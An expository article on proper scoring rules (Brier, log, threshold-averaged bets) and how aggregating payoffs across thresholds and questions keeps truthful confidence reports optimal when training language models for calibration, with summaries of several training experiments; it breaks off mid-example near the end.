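# Training models to report calibrated confidence by averaging truthful payoffs on yes-or-no questions

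## Calibrated confidence, proper scores and training rewards

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give an answer and state the probability that it is right. People and software act on these probabilities. For example, a program may use them to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a wrong answer marked 95% then passes without review. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are correct.

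Methods for training models towards calibration draw on the theory of proper scoring rules, which began in weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score probability forecasts that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. He proposed a payoff whose expected value is highest when forecasters state the probability they actually believe. The same payoff can serve as a reward in training. But a training run generates many payoffs, from many questions and sometimes several from one question, and the designer has to combine them into a single reward. Not all ways of combining them keep honest reporting the best strategy.

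### What a correctness reward leaves out

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The training program gives the model a question, samples several responses, scores each with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many questions, this raises the expected reward, which is the average over the training questions and the responses the model might produce to each. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), this training can in practice produce a model that puts most of its probability on a single output.

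In mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still describes it as a standard choice. Under this reward, a lucky guess scores as much as a careful derivation, and "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. For example, picking one of four options at random scores 0.25 on average, while leaving the question blank scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, on which students sensibly bluff. They asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

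If the model also states how confident it is, the reward doesn't depend on that confidence. A correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, whether the model said 55% or 99%. The reward therefore gives the model no direct incentive to raise or lower its stated confidence, which changes only as a by-product of whatever else the training changes.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this by-product. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA that require combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Correctness rewards raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked the trained model for its confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, the same as for a model that is wrong 37% of the time and reports full confidence on every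 question. The gap had been 0.53 before training, and it shrank because accuracy rose towards the inflated confidence. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Correctness training raised the model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only the confidence levels at which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Those two values match the ones the paper lists for confidence computed from the probabilities of the generated words. For confidence that the model states in words, the measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. Correctness training therefore leaves stated confidence far too high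 but does not reliably make it worse, since whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how accuracy changes.

### Reports and true probabilities

The *outcome* y of a yes-or-no question is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The question may be about the world ("will it rain tomorrow?") or about the model's own work ("is this answer correct?"). The *report* r is the probability that the model states for y = 1. The *true probability* p is the probability of y = 1 given all the information available to the model. A *truthful report* is one with r = p.

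An answer already written is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that its probability of being right is therefore objectively 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. Here p is the probability for that limited predictor. A model without access to a decisive clue may truthfully report 0.7 for an answer that is wrong.

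Calibration is weaker than truthfulness in this sense. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, suppose a language model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of its questions and a 45% chance on the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so if it reports 70% on every question, it passes any test of calibration but hides what a user would most like to know, which is how much more reliable its answers are on the easy questions than on the hard ones.

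Both kinds of failure appear in Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA. They fitted a probe, a small linear model that predicts correctness from the trained model's internal activations. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, was a fairly low 0.10, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right one higher confidence only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the words in the answer was much more informative, at 72% on the same measure, but it was on the wrong scale, with a calibration error of 0.36.

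### Payoffs that are highest at the truth

A *scoring rule* is a payoff S(r, y) that depends on the report and the outcome. It is *proper* if, whatever p is, no report has a higher expected payoff than r = p, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The distinction matters because a payoff that ignores the report altogether is proper: all reports tie. For a fixed answer, the correctness reward is exactly such a payoff. It does not punish honesty about confidence, and it does not reward it. (Conventions vary. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties to minimise, and Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses "proper" for what most authors call strictly proper. Here higher scores are better.)

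The *Brier score* is the squared error (r − y)², which becomes a reward with a minus sign in front. With probability p the outcome is 1 and the reward is −(1 − r)²; with probability 1 − p the outcome is 0 and the reward is −r². The expected reward is therefore

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r). This is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected reward peaks only at r = p.

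The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: ln r if y = 1 and ln(1 − r) if y = 0. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), with derivative

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The sign again depends only on whether r is below or above p, so the log score is also strictly proper. The lowest possible Brier reward is −1, but the log score has no lower bound. A report of 100% on something that turns out false earns minus infinity.

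A third payoff, 1 − |r − y|, encourages exaggerated confidence, although it looks as reasonable as the other two. It is one minus the distance between report and outcome, so it equals r if y = 1 and 1 − r if y = 0. Its expected value is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected payoff. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets this as an exercise.

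With a true probability of 0.7, the expected payoffs are:

| Report r | Brier reward | Log score | Linear payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **−0.210** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.300 | −∞ | **0.70** |

Under the linear payoff, a model that is 70% sure gains 0.12 on average by claiming certainty. Neyman shows the same incentive in an example with three outcomes. A forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and her pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports her true beliefs and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

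Researchers have trained models on a related payoff. The method that Ma and colleagues propose rewards the confidence statement with −|r − target|, where the target is a weighted mix of the response's own outcome and the share of correct answers among all the responses sampled for that question. If the target were the outcome alone, this would be the linear payoff minus 1. If it were the share alone, and the group of responses were large, the target would be almost fixed and the best report would be close to it. With equal weights, a true probability of 0.7, and a group large enough that its share of correct answers is also 0.7, the target is 0.85 when the response is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The report that minimises the expected absolute distance is the median of the target, here 0.85, so the model still does best by exaggerating, though by less than under the linear payoff.

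The paper's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the paper uses. The paper also attributes overly sharp confidence to training against single right-or-wrong outcomes, but the algebra above suggests that the absolute distance causes much of it, since the Brier reward uses the same outcomes and still peaks at p. In the experiments, the flaw did less harm than one might expect. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error was 0.138 with the outcome alone as target, 0.209 with the group share alone, and 0.128 with the mix. One possible reason is that many questions have p close to 0 or 1. Where p is 0.02 or 0.98, for example, a report of 0 or 1 is off by only 0.02.

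Unlike a measure of calibration alone, a strictly proper score also rewards reports for being informative. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, reporting 70% for every question gives an expected Brier reward of −0.21, while reporting 95% for the easy questions and 45% for the hard ones gives about −0.15. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that the average score is best exactly when each report equals the probability of the outcome given the available information. On HotpotQA, the probe that ranked answers hardly better than chance had a Brier score of 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from reporting the model's 63% accuracy every time.

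A theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971 describes all strictly proper scoring rules for outcomes with finitely many possible values. For a yes-or-no question, a truthful reporter's expected payoff under such a rule, plotted against p, is a strictly convex curve, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. Conversely, any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. The payoff for a report r is the height of the curve's tangent line at r, measured at p = 1 if the outcome is yes and at p = 0 if it is no. For the Brier reward, the curve is −p(1 − p). At r = 0.7 its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent's height is −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.49 at p = 0, which match the Brier rewards −(1 − 0.7)² and −(0.7)². Someone who believes p and reports r expects to earn the height of r's tangent at p. That tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so any report other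 than p lowers the expected payoff.

### Incentives and what training does with them

A reward is an incentive for truthful reports if the report with the highest expected reward is r = p. This property of the reward function does not imply that a model wants or plans anything, and it does not guarantee that training will find that report.

The Brier reward gives a model little incentive to correct a report that is already close to the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, a report that is off by 0.05 loses only 0.0025 in expected reward. The reward for a single report of 0.7, meanwhile, is −0.09 if the answer was right and −0.49 if it was wrong, so training has to detect a small difference in expected reward despite much larger variation between responses. Inconsistent reports also lower the expected reward. Fan and colleagues show that if the model samples its report afresh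 each time, the expected squared error rises by exactly the variance of the report. A model that alternates evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore loses 0.01 in expected reward compared with one that always writes 0.7.

Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the correctness reward, which reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six datasets outside training, the error was 0.21, lower than with correctness rewards alone but still well above zero. Fan and colleagues trained another model with the same reward and found that its reports bunched on a few values, so a user setting a confidence cut-off would have only 15 usable settings in mathematics and 12 in code. They saw the bunching in the untrained model as well, so the scoring rule can't be its only cause.

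Training can thus fall short even when the reward favours the truth. But if the reward favours something else, better optimisation takes the model further from the truth, so it makes sense to settle what the reward favours before asking how well training optimises it.

For a single scoring rule, we can use the derivative to check whether the truthful report is best. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends on the outcome but not on the report, does not change the best report. Real designs make more complex changes, such as building a score from many small bets on whether to answer or abstain, rewarding the answer and the confidence together, taking the worst of several scores, or giving a prize to whoever ranks first. The rule that combines many payoffs into one reward is the *aggregation*. It can change which report is best even when each payoff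 favours the truthful report on its own, so we need to know which aggregations keep the truthful report best.

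## One question: averaging answer-or-abstain bets over all thresholds

A designer can set up many small bets on the model's answer to a single question, each with its own payoffs for answering and for saying "I don't know". The model's stated probability determines whether it answers or abstains in each bet. The average payoff across the bets is a proper scoring rule, and which rule it is depends on how much weight each bet gets.

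### One bet at one threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that deducts points for mistakes to discourage bluffing. They renewed their case against grading on accuracy alone in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The quiz instructions state a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

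If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p exceeds t, so answering scores better on average when p is above the threshold, and abstaining scores better when p is below it. With p = 0.7, answering gains 0.4 points on average at t = 0.5, loses 0.2 at t = 0.75 and loses 2 at t = 0.9. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to train one model that answers or abstains correctly at whatever threshold a user sets.

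A single bet gives the designer little information about p. If the model answers at t = 0.5, its chance of being right could be 51% or 99%. The same limit applies if the model reports a probability r and a program answers on its behalf whenever r is at least t. Every report on the same side of t as p then earns as much as the truthful one, so the payoff is proper but not strictly proper. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the misclassification rate, which counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%, is a threshold payoff of this kind with t = 0.5.

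### Averaging over every threshold

To make the exact report matter, Wu and colleagues let the report settle a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1. They first change the payoffs, because the quiz's penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1:

| | Quiz | Rescaled bet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 2t − 1 |
| Wrong answer | −t/(1 − t) | −1 |

Each entry in the second column is the matching entry in the first multiplied by 2(1 − t), plus 2t − 1. This doesn't change which choice is better, because the multiplier is positive and both numbers depend only on the threshold t. With the new payoffs, answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so answering is better exactly when p exceeds t.

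Now suppose that the model reports r and that t is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. At thresholds below r the program gives the answer, which earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, or 2y − 1 for short. These thresholds make up a fraction r of the whole, so they contribute r(2y − 1). At thresholds above r the program abstains, and the contribution is the integral of 2t − 1 from r to 1, which is r − r². Adding the two gives

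r(2y − 1) + r − r² = 2ry − r².

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the result can also be written as

2ry − r² = y − (r − y)².

This is the correctness reward minus the squared error of the report, the same reward Damani and colleagues used. The correctness term matters only when the model also chooses its answer, because some other combinations of accuracy and confidence rewards give the model a higher reward for deliberate mistakes.

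Averaging keeps the truthful report best because reporting r = p leads to the better choice in every bet. Raising the report slightly, from r to r + d, switches only the bets with thresholds between those values from abstaining to answering. Each switch changes the expected payoff by about 2(p − r), which is a gain while r is below p and a loss once r is above it. A model that exaggerates therefore answers at an expected loss when the threshold is between p and r, and one that understates misses expected gains when the threshold is between r and p.

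### How the weights determine the score

Averaging the original quiz payoffs over the same uniform thresholds gives a different score. A correct answer earns 1 at every threshold below r, so it earns r in total. A wrong answer loses the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to r, so its total payoff is r + ln(1 − r). The expected payoff is r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its derivative is (p − r)/(1 − r), so the best report is again p. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward the Brier-log hybrid. It behaves like half the Brier-based reward for small probabilities and like the log score near certainty.

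With a true probability of 0.7, the two averages give these expected payoffs:

| Report r | Rescaled bets: 2ry − r² | Quiz payoffs: Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.292 |
| 0.7 | **0.490** | **0.339** |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.209 |
| 0.99 | 0.406 | −0.392 |

Overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected payoff as much as understating it by 0.2 under the rescaled bets, but nearly three times as much as understating it does under the quiz payoffs. Both averages spread t uniformly, but the quiz has larger stakes at high thresholds, so those thresholds affect its average more.

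To compare weights, we measure each bet against a standard one that pays 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that answering earns p − t on average. On this scale, the rescaled bets give every threshold a weight of 2, while the quiz gives threshold t a weight of 1/(1 − t). If threshold t has weight w(t), the derivative of the expected score with respect to r is w(r)(p − r). For the log score, this derivative is (p − r)/(r(1 − r)), so the weight at threshold t must be 1/(t(1 − t)). This is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 101 at thresholds of 1% and 99%.

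The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that the construction also works in reverse. Given technical conditions that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as immaterial in practice, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question is a weighted sum of threshold payoffs, with no negative weights. If the weight is positive at almost every threshold, the rule is strictly proper. Uniform weight gives the Brier score, and weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. (The threshold payoffs in the theorem differ from the bets here only by a constant factor and by an amount that depends on the outcome alone.)

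The weight at threshold t is the second derivative of Savage's convex curve at t, so the weights and the curve describe the same reward. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, find the weights more intuitive to work with. The curve for the Brier reward, −p(1 − p), has a constant second derivative, so all thresholds count equally. The curve for a single bet is two straight lines that meet at a kink, and its payoff differs only between reports on opposite sides of that kink.

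A designer can also choose the reward for correct answers first and then derive the payoff for wrong ones. *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2026) proves that if the reward for correct answers never falls as the report rises, there is a payoff for wrong answers that makes the pair proper. That payoff is unique up to a constant and a possible extra penalty for claiming certainty. The proof uses the same payoffs as the quiz, 1 for being right and −a/(1 − a) for being wrong. For example, if a correct answer earns r, the matching payoff for a wrong one is r + ln(1 − r), as in the hybrid. The linear payoff that encouraged exaggeration also gave r for a correct answer, but it gave 1 − r for a wrong one, which falls too slowly to discourage false confidence.

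Choosing the weights means judging which decisions matter. A high threshold represents a user for whom a wrong answer is far worse than no answer. Forecasts that serve one user better may serve another worse, so scores with different weights can rank forecasters differently. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, with squared errors of 0.184 and 0.193. Under the log score the Korean agency came last with an infinite penalty, because at least once it had given zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin". The forecasts of the American agency NOAA did better than the Korean ones at every threshold, so they are better under every proper scoring rule, whatever its weights.

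Wu and colleagues also tried the log score's weight, but only for thresholds between a small number ε and 1 − ε. This keeps the reward between −1 and 1, which avoids infinite penalties. But the reward no longer distinguishes between reports above 1 − ε, because no bets have thresholds in that range.

In theory, the best report is the same under all strictly proper weights, but the weights penalise errors on either side of it differently. Tan and colleagues tested whether this difference affects training. They trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with a series of rewards that shifted the weight from low thresholds to high ones. Rewards weighted towards low thresholds penalise overstatement only lightly, and the models trained with them were more overconfident. The pattern mostly held for two other models, although Qwen3-4B was an exception on one mathematics dataset, where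 many of its responses were badly formatted.

The weights affected accuracy as well as confidence. On the easy part of DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, the three-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 53% with correctness rewards and 51% with the Brier-based reward, but only 33% with the Brier-log hybrid. On the other datasets, the hybrid reduced accuracy little or not at all. The incentives alone can't easily explain its drop on DeepMath, since all three rewards favour correct answers. The drop may reflect how training handles rare but very large penalties.

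### A finite number of bets

A program could place a finite set of bets instead of integrating over all thresholds. For example, it could place ten rescaled bets at thresholds t = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the true probability is 0.7, each answer earns 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 on average, while each abstention earns 2t − 1.

| Report | Bets answered | From answers | From abstentions | Average over ten bets |
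|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | **0.49** |
| 0.74 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | **0.49** |
| 0.80 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If the model reports 0.7, it answers at the seven thresholds up to 0.65 and abstains at 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, for an average payoff of 0.49. Any other report between 0.65 and 0.75 leads to the same ten decisions and so the same average. If the model reports 0.9, it also answers at 0.75 and 0.85, where it earns 0.4 each time instead of the 0.5 and 0.7 it would have earned by abstaining, and the average falls to 0.45.

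Averaging over finitely many bets is therefore only weakly truthful. No report has a higher expected payoff than the truth, but every report in the same gap between thresholds has an equal one. If no threshold lies between 0.66 and 0.74, a model with either probability could report 0.7 without lowering its expected payoff. More thresholds narrow the gaps, and with a hundred evenly spaced ones the best reports lie within one percentage point of the truth. The designer can also draw one threshold at random after the model has reported. If the draw can land anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected payoff equals the full average and is highest only for the truthful report, although individual payoffs vary more.

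Ties can be useful for people because they make a score easy to calculate. BitBets is a scheme for forecasting tournaments that players can score with pen and paper. Players are offered a series of bets, each of which wins 1 point if they are right. If they are wrong, the first loses 1 point, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. These are quiz payoffs at thresholds of 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, since t/(1 − t) takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 there. Someone who accepts the first n bets wins n points if right and loses 2ⁿ − 1 if wrong. A forecaster who is 70% sure earns 0.4 points on average by accepting one bet, 0.5 by accepting two and nothing by accepting three. Two bets are best for anyone between 67% and 80%, so players name that range instead of an exact probability.

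Rounding is a separate problem from ties. A language model usually writes its confidence as a whole percentage or a short decimal, even when the reward is strictly proper over the full range. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best available report is then one of the two permitted values on either side of the true probability p, though it need not be the closer one. For example, suppose p is 93% and the nearest permitted values are 80% and 99%. Under the log score, a model does slightly better by reporting 80%, with an expected score of −0.320 against −0.332, because the log score penalizes a mistake at 99% so heavily. With steps of one percentage point, the effect is negligible.

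### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried training a model directly to abstain at the right moments, rather than asking it for a probability. For each training question, they drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, explained the quiz payoffs for that t in the prompt, and rewarded the response by those payoffs. In theory, the best strategy is to answer whenever p exceeds t.

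The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did not learn this strategy. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its refusals hardly depended on the stated threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where mistakes carry no penalty and guessing can only help. And it still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where it should have answered only if certain. Wu and colleagues conclude that random thresholds make the reward too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

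The unbounded penalty may have contributed. If a model has not yet learned to take t into account, its average penalty for a mistake is the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds, which is infinite. Such a model gets a higher average reward by always abstaining than by answering any question it might get wrong. This can only be part of the explanation, because the training algorithm in that experiment, GRPO, rescales the rewards among responses to the same prompt, which limits the influence of very large penalties.

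In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) repeated the attempt with bounded payoffs: 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. They trained the larger Qwen3-14B on factual questions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. As a control, one set of runs had the same varying thresholds in the prompts but always used 0.75 in the reward. Matching the reward to the stated threshold did not consistently improve on this control, and neither did comparing more responses at a time or training on each question at several thresholds. The runs were small, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, so longer training might still succeed. But the results suggest that unbounded penalties were not the only obstacle.

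Announced payoffs can change a model's behavior without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. This is the rescaled bet at t = 0.7, since 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence and listed principles of honest communication, but the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. On PopQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 70% would have gotten less than 30% of its answers wrong, so GPT-5 mini still answered too readily.

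Allowing a model to say "I don't know", with no payoffs, produced more erratic results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions under that instruction, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. Zong and colleagues also tried ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the top ones, matching the share of questions answered under the announced payoffs. This worked slightly better than the announced payoffs for GPT-5 mini, with 32% of the answers wrong, but worse for Llama-3-8B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Models evidently differ in how well they can turn a stated rule into good decisions.

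### Asking for a probability and applying the threshold afterwards

Wu and colleagues got much better results when the model reported a probability and a program applied the threshold later. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the averaged reward, 2ry − r², and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which avoids sorting reports into bins:

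| Training | Calibration error, AIME 2024 | Calibration error, AIME 2025 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.330 | 0.450 | 59.0% | 46.6% |
| Correctness only | 0.223 | 0.301 | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Averaged reward, uniform weight | **0.032** | 0.077 | **75.5%** | 62.1% |
| Averaged reward, log-type weight | 0.075 | 0.084 | 70.1% | **63.8%** |
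| Correctness only, critic's value as confidence | 0.070 | **0.042** | 70.2% | 62.7% |

The averaged reward reduced calibration error sharply without lowering accuracy. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences between methods may be chance, but the gap between 0.032 and 0.223 is large, and it is similar on the 2025 problems. Compared with the failed experiment, the successful runs other than the log-type version also used a different training algorithm, PPO, and the averaged rewards used rescaled payoffs, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to asking for a probability.

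There is still good reason to expect the report to help. With a stated threshold, each training response shows the model the payoff of one decision at one value of t, and the model must learn how its decisions should change with t. With a report, the program makes those decisions by a fixed rule, so the model only has to learn what number to report for each answer, and every response yields a payoff averaged over all thresholds.

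The method in the last row of the table doesn't require the model to report its confidence. PPO already trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and its training minimises the Brier score of that estimate. Wu and colleagues took the prediction at the end of each response and found that it rivalled the stated confidence. The critic may do so well because it learns directly from its errors, whereas the reporting model has to try different numbers to find out which earn more reward.

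Results were more mixed on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. Calibration error was 0.560 with correctness rewards, 0.177 with the averaged reward and 0.061 for the critic. GPT-5, which the researchers prompted for its confidence without further training, had an error of 0.160, slightly lower than the small model's 0.177. But the small model ranked the right answer above the wrong one in about 90% of pairs, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

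The squared errors show what this difference is worth. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, and reporting 68% every time would have given a squared error of 0.218, barely more than the 0.208 it achieved. The small model solved 39.5%. A constant report of that figure would have given 0.239, and its actual reports achieved 0.161. (The gain that the paper's abstract highlights belongs to a variant that combines confidence reports on the separate claims in a solution.)

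The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the model trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.459, down from 0.821 before training. That is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.451 but higher than Grok-4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both Gemini and Grok. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 means its average confidence was still around 50%. Its squared error was 0.341, while reporting 0% for every answer would have scored 0.058. Training improved the ranking of answers, from 56% to 70% of pairs in the right order, much more than it corrected the level of confidence. The critic did better than the trained model on hard mathematics but worse on SimpleQA, where its error was 0.665.

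Terven and colleagues found a similar contrast when they separated the confidence estimate from the model that writes the answers. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained an add-on to estimate whether a proposed answer was correct, using cross-entropy loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, it answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, averaged over the two test thresholds. A simpler filter based on the original model's own calibrated confidence answered only 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. When applied unchanged to another dataset, NQ-Open, the add-on still beat the simpler filter but scored lower than a system that always abstains.

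## Many questions: when an average of scores keeps reports truthful

A training run, like a forecasting contest or an exam, scores many questions, each with its own report and true probability. Truthful reports still earn the best expected score when proper scores are added or averaged over the questions, provided that the designer fixes the questions and their weights in advance. These conditions help explain where real scoring systems go wrong.

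### Why the total splits into separate questions

Suppose there are n questions. Question i has the true probability pᵢ, the report rᵢ, the outcome yᵢ and a positive weight wᵢ. If S is a strictly proper scoring rule, the total reward is

w₁S(r₁, y₁) + w₂S(r₂, y₂) + … + wₙS(rₙ, yₙ).

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so question i contributes

wᵢ [pᵢS(rᵢ, 1) + (1 − pᵢ)S(rᵢ, 0)]

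to the expected total. This term contains no report other than rᵢ. The model therefore maximises the total by maximising each term separately, and because S is strictly proper, each term is highest only at rᵢ = pᵢ. The same holds if different questions use different strictly proper rules. An ordinary average is the case in which every weight is 1/n.

The questions don't have to be independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain in each of two towns. If the towns always have the same weather, her total Brier reward is −0.18 when it rains and −0.98 when it stays dry, which averages −0.42. If the towns' weather is unrelated, there is also a 42% chance that it rains in only one, for a total of −0.58, and the average is still −0.42. Correlation only makes the total more variable, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for shared weather and 0.26 for unrelated weather. The forecasting site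 Metaculus changes the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This leaves the best reports unchanged as long as the site sets the weights beforehand.

The proof needs four conditions. First, the weights must not depend on the reports or the outcomes. Second, the reports must not determine which questions count. Third, the reports must not influence how the questions turn out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) mentions Ebola forecasts, which can provoke responses that change the number of deaths. A language model that reports confidence in its own answer has this kind of influence, because it can write an answer that it expects to be wrong. Fourth, the reward must be the total or a rising linear function of it, which rules out capping the total or giving a prize for the highest one.

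A change of scale that looks harmless can break the last condition. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the average squared error, or Brier score, into a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always reporting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. If everyone answers the same questions, the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. But as a reward for a single question, it equals 1 − |r − y|, the linear payoff that encourages exaggeration. The distortion shrinks with more questions, because the square root then applies to an average that varies less. For 100 independent questions that all have a true probability of 0.7, the best single probability to report for all of them is about 70.2%.

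### Scoring one question at random

A program can also draw a single question at random and use only the score on that question as the reward. If it draws question i with probability wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the expected reward is the same weighted sum as before. As with a threshold drawn at random, truthful reports still maximize the expected reward, although the reward varies more. The draw must not depend on the reports. Its result must also be hidden from the model until it has reported on every question, or the model would have no incentive to report truthfully on the questions that weren't drawn.

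In much of reinforcement learning, each response earns the reward for its own question, and no step computes the average over the dataset. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested them on 965 others. Training with the Brier score as reward gave a mean squared error of 0.165 and a calibration error of 0.057 on the test questions. Always reporting 28.5%, the share of test questions whose answer was yes, would have given a mean squared error of 0.204.

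### Weights that depend on the outcome

GJ Open, a public forecasting site, keeps questions open for weeks or months and lets forecasters update their reports. It scores each forecaster's current report every day and averages the daily scores. Each daily score is proper, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that the average is not, because a question can close early.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise it doesn't happen at all and the question runs for a full year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for the first two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected squared error of

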